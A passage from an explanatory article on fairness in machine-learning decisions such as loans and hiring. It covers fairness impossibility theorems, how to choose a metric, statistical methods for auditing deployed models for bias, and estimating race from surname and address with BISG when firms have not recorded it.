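| TPR and FPR (equalized odds) | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% | 50%, 32% |
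| Precision and selection rate | 32%, 80% | 8%, 5% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |

To equalize precision and false positive rates in this way, the lender would have to turn down 300 more good borrowers in group A. Equalized odds would require 120 more loans to people in group B who default. With equal precision and selection rates, 240 good borrowers in group A would lose their loans. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a yes-or-no decision can equalize both precision and selection rates, but that one group's true positive rate may become very low.

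A lender can also improve one metric at the expense of another by using a different cutoff for each group. In an example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a cutoff of 0.50 for both groups gave them similar precision (73% and 69%) but different false positive rates (27% and 9%). Lowering the second group's cutoff to 0.30 made the false positive and false negative rates about equal across the two groups. Chouldechova's identity implies that the second group's precision fell to about 54%.

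Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that 80% of the people with a score of 80% repay.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

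A model can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly. To see why, let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. Calibration makes a group's scores add up to the number of people who repay. In the loan example:

Group A: 500x + 500y = 500

Group B: 800x + 200y = 200

These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every defaulter scores 0% and every good borrower scores 100%. With equal base rates, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The loan model's calibrated scores average 68% for good borrowers and 32% for defaulters in group A, and 66% and 9% in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to human decision-makers who estimate probabilities.

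Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, as equalized odds requires, the gap between their selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). When base rates differ, that gap is zero only if the model approves good borrowers and defaulters equally often, which makes its decisions no better than chance. Demographic parity can conflict with individual fairness as well. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the most accurate predictions that satisfy demographic parity violate individual fairness.

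In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) extended the result to models that come close to parity. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by either group's TPR − FPR. To keep group B's TPR and FPR at 80% and 5%, the lender must accept gaps totaling at least 22.5 percentage points. They also proved that no finite list of such tests can certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on the list will fail some other test, even when base rates are equal.

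### When approximate fairness is possible

Firms rarely need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested whether a firm could keep the groups' precision, true positive rates and false positive rates all within a small margin of each other. They used five datasets, including Taiwanese loans, Ukrainian school exams and US census responses, which gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a group characteristic. For each combination, a program with access to the true outcomes searched for a selection of people that met all three limits, and it found at least one for 29 of the 32.

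Solutions were more common when base rates were close to each other and to 50%. In the US data on travel times, base rates differed by up to 21 points among racial groups but lay between 48% and 70%. The program found solutions there when it selected anywhere from 5% to 55% of people. For the Ukrainian exam in German, the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, and the program found no solutions. Higher precision and fewer selections also helped. Bell and colleagues conclude that a five-point margin is often enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by up to 20.

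Because the base rates in the loan example differ by 30 points, a lender with precision and true positive rates around 80% cannot bring all three metrics within five points across the groups. A more precise model could meet this limit. With precision of 90% in group A and 85% in group B, and true positive rates of 77.5% and 82.5%, the false positive rates would be 8.6% and 3.6%. The lender could also meet the limit by approving far fewer people. If it approved only 20% of good borrowers in each group and kept its precision at 80%, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, less than four points apart. But people who would default would still be four times as likely to get a loan if they were in group A, and the selection-rate ratio would still be 0.4. Approving fewer people therefore makes a limit in percentage points easier to meet without making the groups' treatment more equal in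 relative terms.

These findings are consistent with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that even approximate versions of their conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The more deviation from the conditions a firm tolerates, the further base rates can be from equal, or prediction from perfect. The search shows only that suitable selections exist. A lender cannot identify them without knowing who would repay, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model to find them.

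Hsu, Nandy and colleagues developed a more practical method in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022). It adjusts a finished model's decisions to satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at once, as nearly as possible. In their experiments, it improved all three with little loss of performance. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal precision can coexist if people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. By Chouldechova's identity, a lender with imperfect predictions could achieve both only if the rule led the two groups to repay at the same rate.

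### How to choose a metric

The choice of metric depends partly on what the firm believes about its records. If it assumes that "we're all equal" despite a gap in base rates, it has a reason to prefer demographic parity. Chouldechova considers that metric well suited to employment and admissions, where proportional selection may be desirable or legally required, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

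Hardt and colleagues favour equal opportunity because people who would repay a loan should have an equal chance of getting one. A perfectly accurate model always satisfies this requirement, so a firm can improve accuracy and fairness together. If a model predicts poorly for one group, the requirement also shifts the burden of its errors from that group to the firm, which can respond by collecting better data.

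Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same cutoff to everyone. If a default costs a lender three times what a repaid loan earns, lending pays whenever the chance of repayment is above 75%. That rule produces the decisions in the loan example. The lender treats equal scores alike, but the error rates differ because most people in group B have low scores. To satisfy the four-fifths rule without changing its decisions in group A, the lender would have to approve 200 more people from group B. Even the best remaining candidates would include 50 people with a score of 20% and 150 with a score of 4%, so only 16 of the 200 would repay. Many of the others could be worse off than if the lender had turned them down.

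Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single cutoff is not always best. A lender might set different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a university might do so because diversity benefits all its students. Their approach also requires trustworthy risk estimates, which may mean using protected attributes where the law allows.

They disagree with Hardt and colleagues about who should lose out when predictions are imperfect. With a single cutoff, the lender refuses some borrowers who would repay but whose files contain little evidence of it, and these borrowers may be concentrated in one group. Equal opportunity makes the refusal rate among borrowers who would repay the same in each group, but the lender may have to turn down some applicants with better scores than others it approves.

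The choice of metric also depends on the consequences of the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, since the main danger is missing someone. For detention, it suggests equal false positive rates, because a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one cutoff to a clinical score needs the score to be calibrated.

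### What wrong labels do to the metrics

Equal opportunity, equalized odds, equal precision and calibration all use labels, so errors in the labels make them inaccurate too. Suppose another 100 people in group B would have repaid, but an earlier loan officer turned them down and the lender recorded them as failures. A model trained on those records also turns them down. The group then has 300 good borrowers, of whom the model approves 160, so the true positive rate is 53%, but the lender still calculates 80% for both groups from its recorded labels.

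Chouldechova raises the same problem with COMPAS, because court data record only the offences that police detect. She cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, tests of the tool's fairness can be misleading.

Demographic parity does not use labels, so label errors cannot distort it. But correcting the rates in a firm's records does not necessarily remove discrimination. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared to be at parity on the usual metrics, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

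## How is bias detected in a model that is in use?

To detect bias in a model that is in use, auditors compare its decisions about real applicants or customers across groups, then look for the cause of any difference. They usually start with selection rates. Calculating these requires only the decisions and each person's group, but many firms have not recorded race. Later steps require recorded outcomes, access to the model's variables, or the ability to run the model on new applications.

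### Choosing the decision and the people

An auditor has to decide which decision to examine and whose results to group together. Bommasani and colleagues found that the grouping can reverse the result. They studied pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play online games and recommends those who score above 0.5. Across all positions, it recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, who had the lowest rate of the four largest racial groups. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, above the 0.8 minimum set by the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants at 82 of the 772 positions with enough data. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for those 82 positions as often as the most favoured group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

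Pooling results across positions can hide disparities because differences at one position can cancel out differences at another. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men for doctor jobs and only women for nursing jobs, which could look balanced overall. US guidelines apply to each job, so it makes sense to audit each position separately. The vendor also tries to remove disparities from every model before deployment, so a test before deployment cannot replace one on real applicants.

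An audit should measure the decision the firm actually makes. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), which covers a tool sold by Eightfold, counts how many people in each group scored above the median. But if an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median and very unequally likely to get an interview. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 published audits of hiring tools and found metrics that did not match how employers used the tools, missing group data, unclear pooling of data and problematic uses of test data.

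A comparison of applicants leaves out people who never applied. Under US guidelines reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a smaller gap may count as adverse impact if the employer discouraged one group from applying. An audit of the model's recommendations also does not show what recruiters do with them.

### Comparing rates and testing for chance

After calculating the selection-rate ratio, an auditor asks whether a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. A model normally gives the same application the same score every time, so chance here refers to who happened to apply. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test:

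z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the underlying rates were equal, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Auditors call the gap between the two rates statistically significant when z is outside that range.

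The ratio and the z-test can disagree, as they do for these two invented firms:

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in groups A and B | 200 and 50 | 20,000 and 5,000 |
| Selection rates | 30% and 22% | 30% and 28.5% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| z | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | −5 to 21 points | 0.1 to 2.9 points |

The small firm fails the four-fifths rule with a gap that could easily be chance, while the large firm passes with a gap that is probably real. This can happen because the ratio measures the size of the gap and does not depend on the number of people. The z-test divides the gap by the error expected in samples of that size, so even a small gap is significant if there are enough people. At the small firm, 22% means 11 people out of 50, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to the 0.8 needed to pass. If the firm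 had four times as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would double to 2.2.

Neither number is enough by itself. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies mainly on the ratio because minor differences become statistically significant with thousands of applicants. *AgentFairBench* (2026), an audit of language-model agents, notes that the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error and is easily triggered in small samples. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. By that standard, neither invented firm has adverse impact. But under the US guidelines, a smaller difference can also count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", so the large firm would have to consider whether 1.5 points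 matters in practice. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere, so the small firm could add earlier applicants for the same job.

An auditor who runs hundreds of tests will get some significant results by chance. Before correcting for this, Bommasani and colleagues found 136 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the results from least to most compatible with chance and sets a stricter limit for those near the top. The correction keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%, and it left 82 positions. The researchers note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

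A non-significant result does not show that the groups' rates are equal. Huang and Hooker propose equivalence testing, in which the firm sets a tolerance in advance and passes only if the data show that the gap lies within it. The outcome of their audit can be pass, fail or insufficient information. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the large firm would pass. The small firm's data cannot support a pass because they are compatible with both no gap and a gap of 20 points.

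### Combinations of attributes

A model can treat men and women equally overall, and Black and white applicants equally overall, but still disadvantage Black men and white women. Suppose each of these four groups has 100 applicants:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants selected | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Black applicants selected | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Both races | 40% | 40% | 40% |

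Separate checks by race and by sex both give a ratio of 1, but comparing the four combinations of race and sex gives a ratio of 0.33. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) warn that checks on single attributes may miss such disparities.

As more characteristics are considered, there is soon too little data to check every combination. Six racial groups, two sexes, three age bands and disability status make 6 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The average position in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications, or about 33 per combination if spread evenly. In practice, some combinations would have only a handful of applicants.

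A subgroup can be too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all rejected, to provide significant evidence of disadvantage. The chance of 35 rejections in a row at that rate is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, the usual limit for one side of a two-sided test. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, where recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants, the same calculation gives a minimum of 72 people.

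Even above the minimum, a test may miss real gaps. According to *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), such checks reach their limit when the statistical uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured. An auditor should therefore list a small subgroup with no significant gap as unresolved rather than fair. The paper also warns that training a model to remove every observed gap can lower its performance to correct gaps that are only noise.

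For small subgroups, Ferrara and colleagues replace the z-test with a Bayesian estimate, which gives a range of plausible gaps without relying on large-sample formulas. They compared their method with a fixed limit of 10 percentage points. In data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, the fixed limit flagged one small subgroup in roughly half of 20 random divisions of the data, although the gap was never statistically significant. In census data, the fixed limit missed a significant gap in a large subgroup.

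### Adjusting for legitimate factors

Selection rates can differ because the groups differ in qualifications or risk, so auditors usually fit a regression to estimate the gap that remains between people who are alike on chosen factors. Huang and Hooker adjusted the premiums quoted by 34 Illinois car insurers for risk and location. Premiums in minority zip codes were still $34 to $158 a year higher than in white zip codes with comparable risk, and every insurer failed the test. They also had to correct the usual formula for uncertainty, because it assumes that prices vary randomly around the regression line, and a pricing model has no such randomness. The correction raised some estimates of uncertainty and lowered others, by a factor of up to 2.6.

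The adjusted gap depends on which factors the auditor includes. If lenders consider payment history but the auditor has no record of it, fair decisions can look biased. Including the wrong factor can make biased decisions look fair. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court established the doctrine of disparate impact. The company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black employees and had little to do with job performance.

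Suppose 100 white and 100 Black employees seek promotion, and 80 of the white employees and 40 of the Black employees have diplomas. The company promotes half of the diploma holders in each group and nobody else, so it promotes 40% of the white employees and 20% of the Black employees, a ratio of 0.5. The diploma rule causes this whole gap, but a regression that adjusts for diplomas would show none, because the promotion rate is the same for both groups among people with diplomas (50%) and among people without them (zero). Adjusting for neighbourhood would hide redlining in the same way.

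Jung and colleagues propose adjusting for risk alone. The auditor uses all the available information, including group membership, to estimate each person's chance of an outcome such as repaying a loan. The auditor then compares decisions about people with the same estimated chance, so a factor such as a diploma counts only as far as it predicts that outcome. The auditor also calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the result. In data on 2.2 million police stops in New York, this method found substantially larger racial gaps in searches than a regression that adjusted for every recorded factor.

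Label bias undermines this method, because a biased model can pass if the risk estimates are biased in the same way. The auditor also has to infer the risk of people the firm rejected from data on those it accepted.

### Comparing the results of those selected

An outcome test compares precision, the share of selected people who succeed, across groups, so the auditor does not have to choose factors to adjust for. A higher success rate in one group suggests that the firm held that group to a stricter standard.

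Success rates can differ even when everyone faces the same cutoff. In an example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. If a lender approves everyone with at least a 90% chance, 95% of its white borrowers and 99% of its Black borrowers will repay. Because the Black borrowers repay more often, the outcome test wrongly suggests that the lender held Black applicants to a stricter standard.

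This is the problem of inframarginality. A double standard affects people near the cutoff, but an average success rate also includes people far above it. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) presents evidence from 4.5 million North Carolina police stops that this problem can make outcome tests misleading in practice.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) reduces false findings of discrimination by reporting it only when a group has both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate. In one example, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and 71% of borrowers in one group repay, compared with 64% in the other. The outcome test, which compares only success rates, would suggest discrimination against the group that repays more often. But that group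 also gets loans more often, so the combined test correctly reports no discrimination.

They proved that the combined test is right if the proportion of applicants from one group steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the chance of success increases. This condition approximately held in their data from an online lending platform, law schools, courts and police stops. It can fail when one group's chances are much more spread out than the other's. In another of their examples, both groups face the same 50% cutoff, but one has a 50% approval rate and a 62% repayment rate, while the other has a 38% approval rate and a 67% repayment rate. The test therefore wrongly reports discrimination against the second group. Credit scores may break the condition, because Blattner and Nelson found that credit files contain less information about minority and low-income applicants. The combined test can also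 miss a real double standard, since it reports nothing when the two comparisons point in different directions.

A firm auditing its own model can often detect bias better because it knows everyone's score. It can compare the later results of people from different groups who scored just above the cutoff. If the recorded results are sound and one group does better at the same score, the model is underrating that group.

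### Sending matched pairs

A matched-pair audit submits two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions. Researchers developed the method to study human employers. In the largest such study, according to Bommasani and colleagues, Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. With a model, an auditor can run thousands of pairs without taking up recruiters' time.

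Because the two applications in a pair are otherwise identical, only pairs with different decisions provide evidence of bias. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. In 40 pairs only the man gets through, and in 20 only the woman does. McNemar's test compares these two numbers:

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.6

If the model also accepts both versions in 260 pairs, the overall selection rates are 30% for men and 28% for women. Those rates would give a z of only 1.0 for two separate samples of 1,000 people. Pairing removes the variation between applicants, so it can reveal much smaller effects.

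*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this kind of audit. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They used language models to write 100 résumés for five jobs, then to produce variants that signalled characteristics such as sex, age or disability. The changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' limits, but the changes in ranking were borderline. One borderline result came from the neutral version, which had no such signal, so an auditor needs a neutral control to see how much small changes of wording affect the ranking. The language model may also accidentally make a variant sound more or less qualified. The researchers reduce this risk by creating the neutral résumé before adding the signal.

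*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a similar check on actual decisions made from tables of records. A program replaces the protected variables with the values of the favoured group, runs the model again and flags any decision that changes. The auditor then reviews the flagged cases, starting with the largest changes in score. As in tests of counterfactual fairness, changing only the protected variables cannot detect bias in a blind model, because the model does not use them as inputs.

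A significant difference in decisions between well-made pairs is strong evidence that the signal itself changed the decisions. Finding no significant difference shows only that this signal had no detectable effect in the applications tested. For example, the pymetrics models score gameplay, so changing an applicant's name would not affect their recommendations, yet the models' selection rates differed by race.

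### Tracing the variables responsible

When an audit finds a disparity, the firm needs to know which variables contribute to it. The most widely used tool for this is SHAP, which divides a model's prediction for one person among the variables. Each variable's share is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the variables' values could become known.

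Suppose a lender's model predicts a 10% risk of default on average and 20% for a particular applicant. Given only the applicant's income, the prediction rises to 14%, and given only the debts, it rises to 18%. Income adds 4 points if it is considered first and 2 if it is considered after debts, for an average of 3. Debts add 8 or 6 points, for an average of 7. Together they account for the full 10-point difference. Averaging the size of these contributions over many applicants ranks the variables by how much they affect the model's predictions.

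Rankings of variables by importance, such as those SHAP produces, are unreliable when the variables are closely related. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Retraining the model on the same data with a different random seed can reverse which of the two appears more important. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that when variables are correlated, no method can rank all of them, match each model and keep the same ranking after retraining. Averaging the results of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but this method reports variables that can substitute for each other as tied. A firm that uses a single SHAP ranking to decide whether a suspected proxy drives its model's decisions could reach the opposite conclusion after retraining.

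The tool's results also depend on how the auditor presents the data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports that grouping ages into ranges moved age from first to fifth in importance for one person, although the model had not changed.

Attribution tools also describe how a model uses its variables, which doesn't establish whether the model is fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that proxies can absorb a protected attribute's importance and so hide discrimination. In Tenev's blind mortgage model, for example, ethnicity would have a SHAP value of zero, although the model reproduced most of the discrimination added to its training records. Conversely, a large contribution from income may be legitimate.

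An attribution score is therefore most useful for choosing which variable to test. The firm can remove or change that variable, retrain the model several times and measure the disparity each time. If the disparity consistently shrinks, the variable probably contributed to it. If the disparity stays the same, other variables may be producing it instead.

### Monitoring over time

An audit covers one period, but the applicants, the model or the cutoff may change later. A firm can track selection rates immediately, but it can't calculate error rates until outcomes are known, and a loan may take years to default. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses Shapley values, the calculation behind SHAP, to look for variables whose contributions to predictions differ between groups. A shift in these contributions can give an early warning,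 but the firm needs outcomes to tell whether the predictions have become less accurate.

Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If a firm tests a fair model every month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result in a year is about 46%, assuming the monthly tests are independent. Waiting for a larger sample or using a stricter significance level reduces false alarms, but either can delay the detection of a real problem. Firms should set the sample size and significance level before seeing the results.

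The firm should repeat matched-pair tests whenever it retrains the model. It should also keep earlier versions so that it can run an old model and its replacement on the same new applicants. If both show a wider gap between groups than before, the mix of applicants has probably changed. If only the new model does, the retraining is the likely cause.

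## How can a firm test for bias when it has not recorded race?

Many firms have no record of race, partly because the law restricts its collection. In the United States, the federal Regulation B generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race or ethnicity for any loan except a mortgage (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). The European Union restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so testing for sex or age bias is legally simpler there.

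Firms that are allowed to ask people their race often get few answers. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in the company's voluntary survey (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). US health plans lack this information for most of their members, partly because collecting it is expensive and partly because people fear discrimination (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). Auditors therefore often estimate race from information the firm already has.

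### Estimating race from surname and address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it, and US regulators later used it to look for discrimination in lending, including in the car loan case that Ally Bank settled for $98 million in 2013. Republican congressional staff attacked the method as "junk science".

BISG starts from a census table that gives the racial breakdown of people with each surname, then adjusts for where the person lives:

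P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the area. P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in that area, and the sum in the denominator covers every group.

Suppose a country has 200 million white and 40 million Black residents, and 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black. One of them lives in an area with 1,000 white and 1,000 Black residents. That area is home to 5 of every million white people and 25 of every million Black people, so:

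P(Black | s, g) = 0.4 × 25 / (0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 5) = 77%

Although the area is evenly split between Black and white residents, living there raises the estimated probability that the person is Black from 40% to 77%, because Black people make up only a sixth of the country. For someone with the same surname in an area with 1,900 white and 100 Black residents, the estimate is 15%.

The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other or when racial categories are broad. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

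The surname table also omits the surnames of about 10% of people. For them, BISG starts from the national racial breakdown instead of one specific to their surname. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that many of the missing surnames belong to minorities. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) uses a model trained on the surnames in the table to predict the racial breakdown for the missing ones.

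### How often the estimates are wrong

Xin and colleagues checked a version of BISG that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They assigned each voter to the most likely group. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Self-reported group | Voters | Given the correct label | Given the label "white" | Share of people with this group's label who belong to it |
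|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% | 86% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% | 74% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% | 67% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% | 20% |

The labels were right for 81% of voters overall, but the method labelled almost a third of Black voters as white. The paper presents the last column as the method's accuracy. An auditor who relied on that column alone would overrate the method, because the column leaves out the Black voters whom the method missed.

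### Why the estimated disparity can be too large or too small

An auditor can use the probabilities in two ways. One is to label each person with the likeliest group and compare the groups as usual. The other is to weight each person by probability:

estimated approval rate of group r = Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that applicant i belongs to group r, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved the applicant and 0 if not. Someone with a 77% chance of being Black counts as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a white one. Weighting avoids assigning each applicant to a single race, but both weighting and assigning can give the wrong disparity even when every probability is correct.

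Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two neighbourhoods. In the first, 80% are Black and 20% are white, and in the second the shares are reversed. An auditor who knows only where each applicant lives gives those in the first neighbourhood an 80% chance of being Black and those in the second a 20% chance. The table shows the gap between white and Black approval rates, in percentage points, under three lending policies.

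| Lending policy | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 50% in the first neighbourhood and 80% in the second, whatever the applicant's race | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| Approves 60% of Black and 80% of white applicants in both | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| Approves 50% of Black and 55% of white applicants in the first, 75% and 80% in the second | 20 | 28 | 17 |

Labelling counts everyone in the first neighbourhood as Black and everyone in the second as white, so it measures the gap between neighbourhoods instead of the gap between races. This makes the disparity look too large under the first policy. Under the second, neighbours of different races are treated differently but get the same label, so the disparity looks too small. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) traces the errors of labelling to these two effects, and whichever is larger determines whether the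 estimate is too high or too low.

Weighting gives everyone in a neighbourhood the neighbourhood's average result, so it misses any difference between neighbours. McCartan and colleagues show that it understates the disparity whenever one group does worse than the other at every combination of surname and address. A model that does not use race can easily produce this pattern, because incomes and credit histories may differ by race even among people with the same surname on the same street.

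Both kinds of error appear in real data. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car-insurance premiums for their zip code, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. With the likeliest-group labels, the gap was $3.42. Random labelling errors would have shrunk the measured gap to about $1.71, but the actual errors and the premiums both varied with neighbourhood. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the same labels made the gap slightly too small. The premiums are for a standard driver and vary only by zip code, age and sex, so errors linked to neighbourhood probably matter more here than they would for a lender that assesses each applicant's finances.

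McCartan and colleagues tested weighting on party registration in North Carolina. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but weighting gave an estimate of 24.1. They then applied a correction, which raised the estimate to 48.5. The correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, area and other recorded characteristics. This assumption fails if the decision-maker reacts to names directly, which is what some hiring audits are meant to detect.

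### When the data give only a range

Without assumptions of this kind, a firm usually cannot determine the disparity from surnames and addresses. Under the third policy above, the lender approves 510 of the 1,000 applicants in the first neighbourhood. Only 200 applicants there are white, so at least 310 of those approved must be Black, and all 510 could be. In the second neighbourhood, the lender approves 790 people, of whom between 0 and 200 could be Black. The overall approval rate for Black applicants is therefore between 31%, which would put the white rate at 99%, and 71%, which would put the white rate at 59%. The true gap could be anything from 68 points in favour of white applicants to 12 points in favour of Black applicants.

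Kallus and colleagues proved that this problem is general and showed how to calculate the narrowest range of possible disparities that fits the data. In a mortgage dataset, with location and income standing in for race, the range was too wide to support a reliable conclusion. The range is narrower when the stand-ins predict race more accurately. In a test of an algorithm that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic variants closely linked to ethnicity were enough to show that the algorithm missed more Asian patients who needed a high dose.

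Assumptions can also narrow the range, if the auditor has some way to check them. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million US tax returns, none of which recorded race. Without assumptions, their range was too wide to show whether the tax authority audited Black taxpayers more or less often than others. After adding assumptions about the errors in their race estimates, they found that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They checked the assumptions on a subset of taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records. Few firms have such records, but a small survey of customers could serve the same purpose if the people who answer resemble those who don't.

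### Asking people directly

A firm can use a voluntary survey to ask people their race instead of guessing it, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. LinkedIn found systematic differences between these two groups when it surveyed its members. Its researchers tried to correct for this by reweighting the answers. They got the direction of the disparity right but not its size, and they would have had to redo the correction for every system they tested.

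People may be more willing to share their race with a third party than with the company judging them. Xin and colleagues favour using trusted third parties, which a 2023 UK government report also promotes. The third party holds the demographic data, links it to the firm's decisions and returns only the results. This arrangement avoids BISG's errors if the data is self-reported, but someone has to set it up, pay for it and keep a second copy of sensitive records secure.

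Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which compares how often guests of different races succeed in booking, uses outside organisations in a similar way. One estimates users' race, and another helps with the calculation. Airbnb protects the data with *k*-anonymity, a standard under which each record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. It also applies *p*-sensitivity, which requires each set of matching records to contain several values of the sensitive attribute, in this case race. If everyone in a set had the same race, anyone who knew which set a person was in would learn that person's race. Meta, too, relies on outside parties to measure racial differences in who sees its advertisements. It estimates race with BISG and adds random noise to the totals.

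### LinkedIn's encrypted test

Osoba and colleagues describe a system LinkedIn built to test for bias within the company without letting any one team see a member's identity, estimated race and results together. One team prepares the race data, and the team responsible for the product being tested holds the scores and outcomes.

1. The first team combines BISG estimates with the survey answers. It first replaces about 5% of the answers with a different group at random, so that no record proves what a member said. It also lowers the highest BISG probabilities slightly, because near-certain values could reveal who had answered the survey.
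2. Each team encrypts its member IDs with its own secret key, and then the other team encrypts them again. The order of the two keys makes no difference, so a member's ID ends up as the same code in both datasets. The first team matches the rows by these codes and deletes them.
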